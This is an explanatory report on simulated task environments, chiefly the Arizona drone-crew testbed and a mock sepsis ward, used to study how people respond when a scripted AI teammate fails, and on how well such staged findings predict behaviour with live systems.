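# Simulated task environments for studying how people respond when an AI teammate fails, and how well they predict behaviour in real use

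## What these studies are and how they work

A simulated task environment is a staged version of a job in which researchers control the goals, roles and flow of information. Many papers call this a "synthetic task environment". To study how people respond when an AI teammate fails, researchers have people work alongside an AI in one of these environments, make the AI go wrong at a planned moment, and record what the people do.

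*Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes one such experiment, from Arizona. A navigator and a photographer sit at computer workstations separated by a partition and fly a simulated reconnaissance drone with a pilot. The researchers have told them that the pilot is a synthetic agent. The three communicate only by typed messages. The navigator sends the next waypoint, the pilot flies there, and the photographer negotiates a suitable altitude and speed, takes the picture and tells the others when it is good. At the second target of the third mission, the pilot moves on before the photographer has taken the picture. The team loses the target unless the two humans notice and direct the pilot back.

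Every study of this kind has a task, a teammate, a failure, a set of measures and a group of participants. The task here is to photograph targets during a 40-minute mission. The teammate is the pilot, played by a trained experimenter in another room who imitates a limited piece of software. In this approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person plays the AI while the participants believe they are working with a machine. The early departure is an injected failure, which means that the researcher causes it at a planned point in the scenario. The measures include the time the team spends at each target, whether it overcomes the failure, its chat messages, and questionnaires on trust and workload. The participants were 44 students in 22 teams.

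The researchers in Arizona also injected other kinds of fault, such as a display that lost its readings. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) calls a display fault an automation failure. It uses "autonomy failure" only for a fault in the AI's own understanding or anticipation, such as the premature departure. People have to respond to the two differently, because a colleague can type out the numbers missing from a display, but when the AI pilot leaves too soon, the fault is in the colleague itself.

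### Teammates and advisers

An AI teammate has its own role in a shared task, and people depend on its actions or its information. The drone pilot is a teammate in this sense because the team can't get its photograph if the pilot flies to the wrong place. An AI adviser only makes recommendations, such as which patient to treat first, and a person such as a doctor decides. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, draw a similar line between machines that support an individual's work, which researchers have long studied as decision support, and machines that act as an equal member of the team. They give the example of a military pilot who sets an autopilot much as someone picks a floor in a lift, but who would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman.

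The AI's role can change how people respond even when the task stays the same. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, describes a simulation of pandemic triage. Teams felt more engaged and more in control when the AI advised and a human decided than when they handed all decisions to the AI.

Several of the best studies with experts test an adviser rather than a full teammate. A doctor who distrusts a recommendation can ignore it and carry on, but if the photographer ignores the pilot's mistake, the drone still flies on to the next target. Findings about how professionals handle bad advice therefore may not apply to how they would handle a teammate that has already acted.

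### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which Lyons and colleagues describe as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects a good outcome. Reliance is what a person does with the AI's output, such as following, checking or overriding it. A photographer who reports little faith in the AI pilot but never checks where the drone is going has low trust and high reliance. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong.

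People's answers to a trust questionnaire don't always predict how much they rely on an AI. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, participants complied twice as often when they could see why a route planner recommended redirecting a drone, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that people under time pressure may rely on an AI's suggestions even while they judge the AI to be less useful. Yet their coding scheme counts a study as measuring "trust" whether it measures the attitude or uses reliance or compliance as a stand-in. A finding that "trust fell after the failure" can therefore mean either that people changed their answers on a form or that they changed what they did.

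### Fidelity and validity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real job, and it can vary between aspects of the same simulation. The drone station's visual fidelity is modest, since the crew works with ordinary monitors and a chat window. Its mental demands are closer to those of the real job, because each operator has information that another needs and must pass it on in time.

Validity concerns a study's conclusions. Internal validity is whether the study shows that the factor the researcher manipulated caused the observed difference. For example, Lematta found that teams sent more novel messages in missions that introduced new kinds of failure. But most of these failures came early, when the teams were still learning to work together, so practice alone might explain why novel messages later became rarer. Lematta answers that novel messages increased again in the tenth and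 last mission, which brought a simulated cyber-attack. This supports Lematta's conclusion, but Demir and colleagues report that the tenth mission also had a heavier workload than the others, which might explain the increase instead.

External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Students aged 18 to 36 flew the simulated drone, and a trained military crew might respond differently. Lematta also doubts that the results would apply to more varied work, such as identifying victims after a natural disaster.

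A study has ecological validity if its conditions represent those of the real work. From the second mission to the ninth, something went wrong at two of the 11 or 12 targets in each mission, so crews had good reason to expect trouble. Lematta acknowledges that real teams may work together for long periods without any such event. Scheduling failures this often gives researchers plenty of comparable events to analyse but makes the task less like real work, so a study can be strong on one sort of validity and weak on another.

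### From air-defence crews to a synthetic pilot

Team simulators are much older than AI teammates. RAND, the American research organisation, ran a series of air-defence experiments between 1952 and 1954 (*The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*). *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) describes four of them, each with about forty men over six weeks. The staff built a replica of the workplace, using some stagecraft, and computers generated the information that reached the crew. The crews faced increasingly hard situations and received reports on their performance. They learned to handle several times their original load, mainly by separating important information from unimportant and by shortening their procedures.

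Two of the limits Chapman acknowledged in the method apply directly to AI teammates. The first is that a simulation has to respond as it runs when people's actions affect the problem. The RAND staff could compute the air situation in advance because the crew's actions hardly affected it. An AI teammate is an extreme case of the opposite, since people question it, correct it and give it orders. The second limit is that researchers can simulate only what they understand. Chapman was confident about simulating an aircraft's path and its detection by radar, but much less so about the effect of pricing practices on a national economy. Staging a realistic AI failure requires knowing how that AI really fails, which is partly guesswork for a system that nobody has used yet.

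From the 1970s psychologists developed microworlds, which are similar to team simulators but smaller. In a microworld, a participant manages a computer model of a complicated situation, such as a company, for a time. According to the psychologist Funke, psychologists developed microworlds partly because traditional intelligence tests predicted performance poorly outside academic settings. The subtitle of Dörner and Brehmer's *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds* (1993) presents the method as a way out of the cramped laboratory that avoids "the deep blue sea of the field study". They argue that a microworld keeps much of the real problem's complexity while letting the experimenter control what happens. Funke is more cautious, writing only that such simulations "seem to possess" ecological validity in the eyes of their proponents. This caution is fair, because a task can be as complex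 as running a factory and still leave out the boredom, the colleagues and the consequences.

The drone laboratory in Arizona applied the same compromise to teams. *Acquiring Team-Level Command and Control Skill for UAV Operation* (Cooke, Pedersen and colleagues, 2006) presents the laboratory's simulator as a middle ground between highly artificial laboratory tasks and field conditions that researchers often cannot control. The laboratory dates from 1997, and its early crews consisted of three humans. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports how researchers later replaced the human pilot with a computer model of human cognition that had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. People kept the other two roles.

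The replacement also changed the task for the humans. Crews had spoken over an intercom, but the laboratory moved them to typed chat, partly because the model handled text better than speech (real command centres were also moving to text). Among other things, the researchers wanted to learn from the model's shortcomings what coordination people need from a machine. At that stage, the shortcomings were errors the model made on its own, and the researchers had not planned them.

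Although the researchers had spent years building a synthetic pilot, they went back to a human pilot for the later experiment, in which the pilot leaves too early. This time the pilot was an experimenter who, as Cooke (2019) writes in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, "failed in specific ways at specific times". Comparing teams requires every team to face the same mistake at the same target, and a trained person can do this reliably. However, the participants are then responding to a researcher's idea of an AI failure.

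### Where the research is done now

The most recent overview is a review by Kargarnovin and colleagues of 104 peer-reviewed empirical studies from 2015 to August 2025, selected from 1,084 database records and a few additions from reference lists. It covers AI advisers as well as teammates and is not limited to injected failures.

| Domain of the study | Share of the 104 studies |
|---|---|
| General teamwork, no single industry | 22% |
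| Gaming and entertainment | 19% |
| Aviation, military and defence | 12% |
| Emergency response and public safety | 11% |
| Healthcare | 9% |
| Engineering and design | 8% |
| All others | 21% |

Aviation and defence, emergency response and healthcare make up about a third of the studies, but this does not show that researchers increasingly examine human-AI teams in operational settings, as the reviewers suggest. The reviewers assigned each study to a domain by its task setting or intended use, so a study in which students fly a simulated drone at a university counts as military and defence. The label describes the scenario participants act out and doesn't indicate whether anything was at stake for them. The review's summary table also doesn't separate laboratory work from field work.

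The same problem affects the review's main trend, a shift since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings toward applied, higher-stakes ones. The evidence is a map of keywords, coloured by the average publication year of the papers that use them, in which "healthcare" and "trust" turn up in more recent papers than "machine learning" and "decision-making". This is decent evidence that what researchers write about has changed. A yearly count of studies in hospitals or control rooms would be evidence of a move into real work, but the review does not contain one.

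The reviewers also did not formally appraise the quality of the studies. They argue that a single scoring instrument would not suit designs that range from laboratory experiments to field studies. This is reasonable, but they also give quality evaluation as a reason for choosing a systematic review. Without an appraisal, careful and weak experiments count equally in the totals. The review is a good guide to what researchers have studied (performance was the main subject of 24 studies and trust of 15), but it gives little indication of how strong the evidence is.

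The review's call for studies that follow people over time and in their actual work is easier to accept, because the results it describes seem to depend on the setting. In a game where players talked with an AI, misunderstandings were frequent, but the players stayed calm and blamed both themselves and the machine. In a simulated intensive care unit, adding an AI agent changed how the staff interacted and how well they performed. The reviewers infer that the consequences of a breakdown depend on how much room the situation leaves for error. That is plausible, but the intensive care unit was also a simulation, and no patient could be harmed in either study.

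All of these studies stage the AI's failures, so their conclusions may hold only partly for real ones. A simulator study might correctly show that people catch one kind of failure more often than another (relative validity) but give a badly wrong estimate of how often they catch either (absolute validity). Relative validity may be enough for choosing between two designs of an AI pilot, but deciding whether a crew can safely fly with one at all requires absolute validity.

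## Why researchers simulate failures instead of studying live systems

Staged failures may differ from real ones, so researchers could instead watch people work with AI systems already in use. They have several reasons for not doing this, some stronger than others.

### Harm

Researchers may not give a patient with sepsis the wrong dose to see whether the doctor notices. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hourly decisions about fluids and drugs can determine whether the patient lives. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) therefore showed doctors dangerous AI advice in a mock ward with a mannequin, "without any risk to patients".

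Even research described as field work may not involve real patients. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), participants worked with a robot for 15 minutes to save a mannequin representing a 12-month-old boy in cardiac arrest. Professional actors played the family, and the study took place during a training event at a medical simulation centre. The researchers wanted a more realistic setting than a laboratory, but noted that new robots can cause unexpected problems in critical settings.

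The risk of harm rules out deliberately causing an AI to fail in a real ward, but researchers can still watch for failures that occur on their own in systems already in use. Keeping a system away from real work has risks too. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that did well on past records but worsened outcomes in live use. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a similar case. An AI for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of obstacles researchers discovered only in the field.

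A mock ward might have exposed the trouble with the kidney alerts, since the earlier test had used old records. The obstacles in the Thai case are harder to simulate because they lay in the clinics' surroundings and, as Chapman acknowledged, researchers can simulate only what they understand.

### Systems that nobody uses yet

A simulation can also include an AI that doesn't exist. Festor and colleagues invented the AI's doses, and the kind of system they imitated was not yet in clinical use. In *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe describe a space-mission scenario in which a person played an untrustworthy robot in a lunar colony. Researchers who waited for a real colony would learn about such problems too late to influence the robot's design.

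Sometimes the AI exists but isn't good enough for the role. In 2022, the National Academies committee wrote in the chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* that current AI systems "fall substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate".

The committee still wanted research on AI teammates, because setting out the criteria would give builders a target. It was responding to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who had argued that the word "teammate" would mislead users and that designers should aim for "supertools" under human control.

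This is a sound reason to simulate, but only until people start using the system. After that, its real failures are better evidence than a researcher's guesses about them.

### Rarity

Serious failures may be too rare to study by waiting for them. If an AI errs with probability p each time someone uses it, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the AI errs once in 1,000 uses on average, a researcher who observes 1,000 uses has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of seeing no errors and therefore learning nothing about how people respond to them.

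Studies also need more than one error to analyse. If the AI makes one error per 1,000 uses, a study needs about 30,000 uses to expect 30 errors, and about 40,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least 30. Even 30 is a modest number, since a study comparing two screen designs would have only 15 errors for each.

| Failure rate | Chance of no error in 1,000 uses | Uses for a 95% chance of at least one error | Uses to expect 30 errors |
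|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | practically zero | about 60 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 | 300,000 |

At one error per 1,000 uses, a ward that consulted its AI 20 times a day would take just over four years to see 30 errors. If only one error in ten could hurt someone, seeing 30 such errors would take 41 years. In simulation, Lematta's drone crews each met 16 planned failures in eight missions. At one failure per 1,000 targets, a crew would have to fly about 1,400 missions to meet that many.

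Rare failures are also hard to measure in tests of AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR explains that an accurate figure for 99% would require many more tasks.

The rarity of failures is a bigger problem with some systems than with others. If an AI errs once in 20 uses, a researcher can observe plenty of failures within weeks. Software that logs every use can also record 30,000 uses quickly, but someone still has to find the errors. If an expert needed five minutes to check each use, checking them all would take 2,500 hours.

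Researchers can produce many failures in simulation, but these may not be the kinds that matter in real use. According to the National Academies committee, the rare events that take an AI beyond its limits often involve subtle interactions that nobody anticipated, so researchers can't easily script them. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that their scripted runs yield less data than actual systems would, but note that critical disturbances are rare in actual systems too.

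### Comparisons and right answers

Simulating an AI failure lets researchers compare how people handle the same case with and without the failure. Festor and colleagues wrote a safe and an unsafe version of the AI's advice for each patient and showed them to different doctors. Live work rarely allows this comparison. An AI may well go wrong mostly on unusual or difficult cases, where people working alone would also do worse. If doctors make more mistakes when the AI errs, the cause could be the AI's error or the harder case.

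A hospital could make part of the comparison by randomly choosing which doctors see the AI's advice. That would show the effect of having the AI, with its errors at their natural rate, but not what a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation would have done had the recommendation been right.

In a simulation, the researcher also knows when the AI has failed, even if no participant notices. In live work, such a failure may never be recorded, so incident reports are likely to leave out many cases of overreliance, which are often the ones researchers most want to find.

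Simulation helps less when experts disagree about what counts as a failure. The best doses for an individual sepsis patient are unknown, and doctors in Festor and colleagues' mock ward prescribed widely different amounts when given identical information. The researchers therefore made the unsafe doses extreme and had specialists check the scenarios. This restricts the study to errors that most specialists would recognise, and the researchers accept that it may exaggerate how often doctors would stop bad advice. They also note that designers want AI systems to improve on current practice, so advice that looks wrong to a doctor will sometimes be better than the doctor's own plan. A simulation can't show which is better, because no real patient receives the dose.

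### Access, secrecy and liability

A company or hospital can refuse to let researchers in, or let them in but restrict what they publish. In November 2026 METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes that study as heavily redacted. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam accuses Anthropic of forcing METR to remove the most compelling evidence. But he also credits OpenAI with publishing detailed data on how its own staff use AI, and Google with starting to do the same, which suggests that secrecy is partly a company's choice and can change.

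Liability is a harder obstacle to remove from live studies. A record of a doctor following bad advice from an AI could become evidence in a lawsuit, so both the doctor and the hospital have a reason to keep it from outsiders. Festor and colleagues suggest that one way to define an unsafe recommendation is to ask which decisions could make the user legally liable. A mock ward avoids the problem because no patient can sue, but it also removes a pressure that real doctors work under. A doctor who fears being blamed for overriding the AI, or for obeying it, may act differently from one who doesn't.

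### Official calls for testbeds

The National Academies committee drew on several of these arguments in 2022 when it called for "substantially improved testbed availability", beyond what the US Air Force then had. A testbed is a reusable setup for running such studies. The committee wanted testbeds that people could use remotely as well as in person, and that were modular, so that researchers could swap algorithms or datasets without rebuilding everything.

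It described simulation as suited to basic research but not as a replacement for real-world testing, since more applied questions need real conditions or something close to them. It identified three sources of uncertainty in a human-AI team: the people, the environment and the AI's blind spots. It warned that a testbed without real-world uncertainty would miss a critical element of the research. It therefore recommended testbeds that contain real-world data and remain in use after a system enters service, so that people can retest the system whenever the software or the conditions change in important ways. It also suggested disaster management as a possible stand-in for military operations.

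The Air Force has continued to pay for this kind of work. Charles River Analytics' *Developing a testbed for evaluating human-AI collaboration to enable safer, smarter interactions* announces a further $1.7 million from the Air Force Research Laboratory for a platform on which researchers can compare interface designs for human-AI teams. A contractor's announcement is weak evidence that the platform will address the committee's concerns, but it does show that demand continued after the first round of work.

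### How far "too early" still holds in 2026

AI is now ready to study in live use for software and much office work. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the leading models' horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November, adding tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

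Naam objects that real work is much messier than these tests. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam calculates that the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times Google's. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Results are also weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

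These are good reasons to doubt that AI can replace the people it works with, but they don't justify delaying research on how those people respond when it fails. That research needs an AI that is good enough for people to use but still fails. An agent working at its 50% horizon fails on half its tasks, so 60 tasks would give a researcher about 30 failures. Researchers can already ask workers about failures they have experienced. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants read about five types of agent failure, said how often they had experienced each one, and described the most recent case. People can only recall failures they noticed, but records from live human-agent teams can show some of the ones they missed.

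In much of medicine, defence and spaceflight, it is still largely too early to study live systems. Some medical systems, such as the eye-screening system and the kidney alerts, were in live use years ago. But the sepsis-dosing systems that Festor and colleagues imitated had not reached patients when their study was published in 2025. In defence, a 2023 National Academies study described the Air Force's adoption of AI as limited and slow. Aerospace America has since reported a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which AI software helped a squadron make battle-management decisions, and average decision time fell sevenfold. That trial was an exercise, so researchers studying it would still be watching people respond to staged events. Some of this evidence is a few years old, and adoption may have sped up.

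A live study can be too early, because the system is not yet in use, or too risky, and only the first objection fades with time. When a sepsis-dosing system enters hospitals, researchers will be able to observe the mistakes it makes by itself, but they still won't be allowed to plant a wrong dose, however good the system has become. The risk is often easier to contain in software. A company could, with its staff's agreement, plant a fault in an AI agent's code and remove it before release. It could not safely do the same with an agent that sends payments or deletes customers' files.

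Errors also become rarer as AI improves, which makes them harder to study in live systems. If an AI goes from one error in 100 uses to one in 10,000, researchers need to observe 300,000 uses instead of 3,000 to see 30 errors. People may also check the AI less by then, because it is nearly always right.

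## The task and the scripted AI teammate

People can ignore an AI's failure if they don't need the AI. To study how a team copes with a failure, researchers need a task that stalls when the AI teammate fails, and control over when it fails. Researchers at Arizona State University designed their simulated drone station to provide both.

### Why nobody can take a photo alone

The three crew members see and control different things, so each depends on the others. They steer the drone between waypoints, which are points on its route. Some waypoints are targets and others are hazards to avoid.

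| Role | Sees | Controls | Needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | The map, each waypoint's restrictions, the drone's speed and altitude | The flight plan | Word that the photo is good |
| Pilot | The current route and the drone's instruments | Speed, altitude and course | The next waypoint and its restrictions, and the altitude and speed that suit the camera |
| Photographer | The camera settings and the drone's status | The camera | How close the drone must be to the target, and a suitable altitude and speed |

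The instructions to participants use a target called H-area as an example. The navigator sees that the drone must fly there at 50 to 200 knots and come within five miles, and types this to the pilot. The photographer needs the drone above 3,000 feet and asks the pilot to climb. Only the pilot can change speed or altitude, so the pilot has to meet both requirements. Once the drone is in range, the photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) call these steps information, negotiation and feedback in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. The process stops if any of the three team members does not communicate.

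Slow communication also lowers the team's score. The team starts each target with 1,000 points, loses one for every second the drone spends within range, and loses another 200 if it misses the photo. The crew can talk only by typed chat, so the researchers get a complete record of who told whom what, and when.

Cooke, who leads this research, states the design principle on a slide: "Interdependence requires interaction, communication, & coordination." Some tasks involve much more interdependence than others. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes a scale that earlier researchers developed for ordinary workplaces. Call-centre workers, who each handle their own calls, are at the bottom. The assembly line, where work passes in one direction, comes next, followed by work that passes back and forth between neighbours. Teams in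 which anyone may have to deal with anyone else are at the top. The drone crew's routine is mostly back-and-forth, but a failure can move it to the top of the scale, because someone may suddenly need information from a colleague who doesn't normally supply it.

Blocks World for Teams is a game in which people and software agents carry coloured blocks to a drop zone in a set order. Asiala and colleagues note that a player could probably finish the task alone, but more slowly. If an agent broke down, a participant might fetch the blocks alone, and the researcher would learn little about teamwork.

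### What to look for in a testbed

To choose a testbed for the company Sonalysts, Asiala and colleagues surveyed military experts and researchers and reduced 289 survey entries to eight criteria. Four concern the software: what it costs to set up, how easily researchers can modify it and get data out, and whether it has tools for writing scenarios. The other four concern the research. The testbed should measure how a team works as well as what it achieves, and offer tasks that are easy to learn but can be made harder. It should also have several roles that either a person or an agent can fill, and accept agents of differing ability.

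They also compare testbeds on three dimensions: how far teammates depend on each other, how sophisticated the agents can be, and how closely the task resembles the real job. They wanted strong dependence and at least moderately sophisticated agents for their own research, and cared less about resemblance. This is reasonable for basic research on teamwork, but a company deciding whether to deploy a particular system would need all three.

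Some of these aims conflict. Commercial games look good and run well, but Asiala and colleagues warn that a complex game can take so long to learn that beginners' mistakes hide the effect under study. Participants learn the drone task in about an hour, but it is still demanding. Some teams can't photograph every target in time even when nothing goes wrong.

None of the eight criteria directly covers whether a researcher can make the teammate fail at a chosen moment. This control is essential for a failure study, and it is one of the reasons Johnson and colleagues give for using a hidden human.

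### The hidden pilot

*Vero* (Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the Wizard of Oz method to the early 1980s, when researchers used it to test computer systems that people could address in ordinary language, long before computers could understand it. In the drone experiments, the experimenter playing the pilot follows a script for what to type, when to type it and how to fly.

The experimenter uses a fixed set of messages modelled on the laboratory's earlier working synthetic pilot. In routine conditions, the scripted pilot understands requests and asks for information at the right times. According to Lematta, it also shares the original's weaknesses: it never confirms that it has understood a message, doesn't anticipate what colleagues need and misses subtle signs of how they are doing. In the standard script that Johnson and colleagues used, it waits 60 seconds before sending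 information or requesting what it lacks. Cohen, Demir and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, add that the restricted vocabulary helped make the story believable.

Johnson and colleagues gave the AI the pilot's role because the pilot interacts with both other roles and a working agent already existed for it. Having a person play the AI let them test many kinds of AI behaviour without first building the AI, and stage errors that no developer would want in a real product.

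The researchers told participants that the pilot was synthetic and gave each of them a reference sheet on how to communicate with it. The sheet, which Lematta reprints, recommends writing in full sentences, avoiding cryptic abbreviations and putting all the information about a waypoint in one message. It also tells participants not to send colleagues unnecessary information, because one of them is synthetic. This is sensible advice for working with a limited program, but it also influences the behaviour that the researchers went on to measure, since a participant who volunteered little information may have been following the instructions.

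The sheet also refers to the pilot's work as "his or her piloting task" and warns that the pilot may not be a native speaker of English. Cohen and colleagues later counted words such as "he" and "she" in the chat as signs that participants saw the pilot as humanlike, but some participants may have picked up these words from the sheet.

### Twenty-two teams and six kinds of failure

Harrison, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, examined how the 22 teams from Lematta's study used the chat during failures. Each team flew ten missions over two seven-hour sessions, one or two weeks apart. Missions had 11 to 20 targets. The first mission ran normally, and each of the other nine contained one automation failure and one autonomy failure, which the team had limited time to overcome.

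| Failure | What happens | How the team can overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation I | The photographer's screen loses the drone's status, such as its distance and bearing to the target | The photographer gets the information from the pilot |
| Automation II | The pilot's screen loses altitude and airspeed | The photographer tells the pilot |
| Automation III | The pilot's screen also loses time, distance and bearing | The photographer and the navigator both supply information |
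| Autonomy I | The pilot keeps asking a question that a colleague has answered | The colleague sends the details of the next target |
| Autonomy II | The pilot leaves before the photographer has had time to take the photo | Either human notices and directs the pilot back |
| Autonomy III | The pilot misunderstands and does the wrong thing, such as adjusting altitude for the wrong target | The navigator sends the details of the next target, or the photographer repeats the altitude for this one |

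Participants can't see the pilot's screen, so they learn of two of the three automation failures only through its messages. In both an Automation II and an Autonomy I failure, the photographer sees the pilot asking for information, but in an Autonomy I failure the pilot keeps asking after it has had an answer. The researchers define the categories clearly, but participants have to work out from the chat which failure is happening.

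Two experimenters independently classified the messages and agreed closely. They distinguished volunteering information, such as a status update or a suggestion ("pushing"), from asking for it ("pulling"). To compare teams, they divided the number of each kind of message by the minutes the team spent on the situation, and sorted the teams into high, medium and low performers.

| Messages per minute | No failure | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
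|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering, high performers | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Volunteering, medium performers | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Volunteering, low performers | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Asking, high performers | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Asking, medium performers | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Asking, low performers | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

All three groups volunteered more when something failed. When a display failed, the low performers' rate rose by a larger percentage than the high performers'. The groups differed most when the pilot itself was at fault. High performers volunteered 28% more in autonomy failures than in automation failures, while low performers volunteered only 6% more, which was not statistically significant.

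The best teams also asked more questions as failures became harder. Harrison and colleagues had expected them to ask fewer, because anticipating what a colleague needs saves time. Asking more makes sense if the pilot is confused, since its colleagues first have to find out what it thinks it is doing. The total number of chat messages didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the high performers weren't simply chattier.

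The comparison can't establish that volunteering information helps a team through an AI's failure, because the researchers grouped the teams partly by how many failures they had overcome, along with their mission score and how quickly they dealt with targets. The "high performers" were therefore, by definition, largely the teams that dealt well with failures. Overcoming a failure can also involve volunteering information, since a team has to send information to a confused pilot to correct it. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge some overlap, but argue that a team could in theory overcome every failure by either volunteering information or asking for it.

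The rates also depend on how quickly a team works. If a fault takes four messages to fix, a team that fixes it in two minutes sends 2.0 messages a minute, while a team that sends the same messages over four minutes sends 1.0. The high performers' higher rate may therefore be partly a result of their speed. An experiment that told randomly chosen teams to volunteer more information would give better evidence of what helps.

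Lematta grouped 19 of the same teams slightly differently and counted messages that were new in their content, sender or recipient. High performers averaged about 46 per mission, low performers 36 and medium performers about 22, so varied communication doesn't by itself distinguish good teams from bad ones.

Cohen and colleagues report that teams got better at overcoming automation failures over the ten missions and worse at overcoming autonomy failures, although they overcame similar proportions of each overall. The decline could reflect a change in the mix of failures, since by Lematta's schedule one of the three autonomy failures in the first session was of the simplest type, but only one of the six in the second. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports how quickly teams devised a new way of working and put it into practice, and finds that they were more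 resilient in automation failures than in autonomy failures.

Trust depended on the participant's role. Cohen and colleagues found that photographers began by trusting the pilot more than navigators did, but their trust fell significantly by the end of the second session. The photographer has to negotiate with the pilot at every target and loses the picture if the pilot leaves early. Averaging trust across the whole team might hide this difference.

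### Training people to work with a fallible pilot

Johnson and colleagues used an earlier failure experiment to design training. They compared its three most effective teams with its three least effective, and concluded that teams needed to share information quickly during automation failures and be persistent with the pilot during autonomy failures. They then recruited 30 new teams and gave ten coordination training, ten calibration training and ten ordinary training. Each team flew five missions in a single session.

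In the coordination training, the pilot demonstrated prompt communication during one practice mission by waiting only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending or requesting information. Slides also encouraged participants to share what they knew. The calibration training addressed participants' expectations of the pilot. The researchers told them that it was still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice it responded slowly, and a researcher prompted participants to send the message again.

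Teams that received coordination training were more likely than the control group to overcome autonomy failures, but the training didn't help with automation failures, as the researchers had expected it to. The trained teams also handled targets faster and volunteered more information for each request they made. One practice mission with a prompt pilot apparently changed how the humans communicated for the rest of the day, even though the pilot was slower again afterwards.

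This result is promising but not yet secure. The researchers analysed only three autonomy failures per team, so the main comparison rests on about 30 failures in each group. One of the three was a simulated hijacking of the drone, which is rather different from a misunderstanding. The hidden pilot may also have biased the result. Whoever played the pilot in training had to know which script to follow, and if the same person played it in the later missions, they could have unintentionally helped the better-trained teams.

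Calibration training had a narrower effect. Agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" was lower at the end in the other groups but held steady in the calibration group. A longer questionnaire on the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no such effect, and the training didn't significantly improve performance. Steady trust isn't necessarily well calibrated, because calibrated trust must match the pilot's actual reliability. The calibration group ended up trusting the pilot more than the other groups did, although the pilot had failed on the same schedule for everyone.

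Johnson and colleagues suggest that trust made little difference to performance because only the pilot could fly the drone. Participants who distrusted the pilot could either keep working with it or give up. This dependence on the pilot makes the task good for studying teamwork but poor for studying whether distrust leads people to take over. Studying that requires a task in which participants can take over from the pilot.

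### Working agents, fixed scripts and language models

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) built a task of this kind with a working agent. Sixty participants each flew one aircraft while a rule-based program flew another, and together they had four minutes to identify targets and weapons. Participants could send the agent to a location, set its priorities or let it act on its own. Some gave it no commands in four rounds, while seven directed it so closely that they neglected their own aircraft.

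Before the mission, a third of the participants read a six-page description of the agent, a third practised with it and a third did neither. The groups' average scores were almost the same, but the first two groups were quicker to give the agent the dangerous work of identifying weapons, which suited it because its aircraft was harder to damage. Participants who had practised with the agent were also more willing to let it decide for itself.

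Bowers and colleagues injected no failures, so the study shows how people rely on an agent that works as designed. Researchers could add failures by changing the public code. But the agent's behaviour depends on where the participant has sent it, so the same fault might ruin one person's mission and never affect another's.

Lematta summarises a study of the drone laboratory's working synthetic pilot, in which McNeese and colleagues compared three kinds of crew over five missions. Crews led by an experienced human pilot did best. Inexperienced crews with the synthetic pilot performed about as well as inexperienced crews of three humans, but more often asked for information instead of offering it. The synthetic pilot didn't anticipate what its teammates needed, and the humans seemed to respond by anticipating less themselves. Researchers could later write this weakness into the hidden pilot's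 script because they had seen it in a real agent.

A fixed script gives participants a more consistent experience than a hidden human does, because the computer shows prepared messages and nobody improvises. Scripts suit an adviser better than a teammate, because people ask a teammate questions that the researchers didn't foresee. Festor and colleagues could prepare their sepsis doses in advance because doctors only had to see a recommendation and decide what to do.

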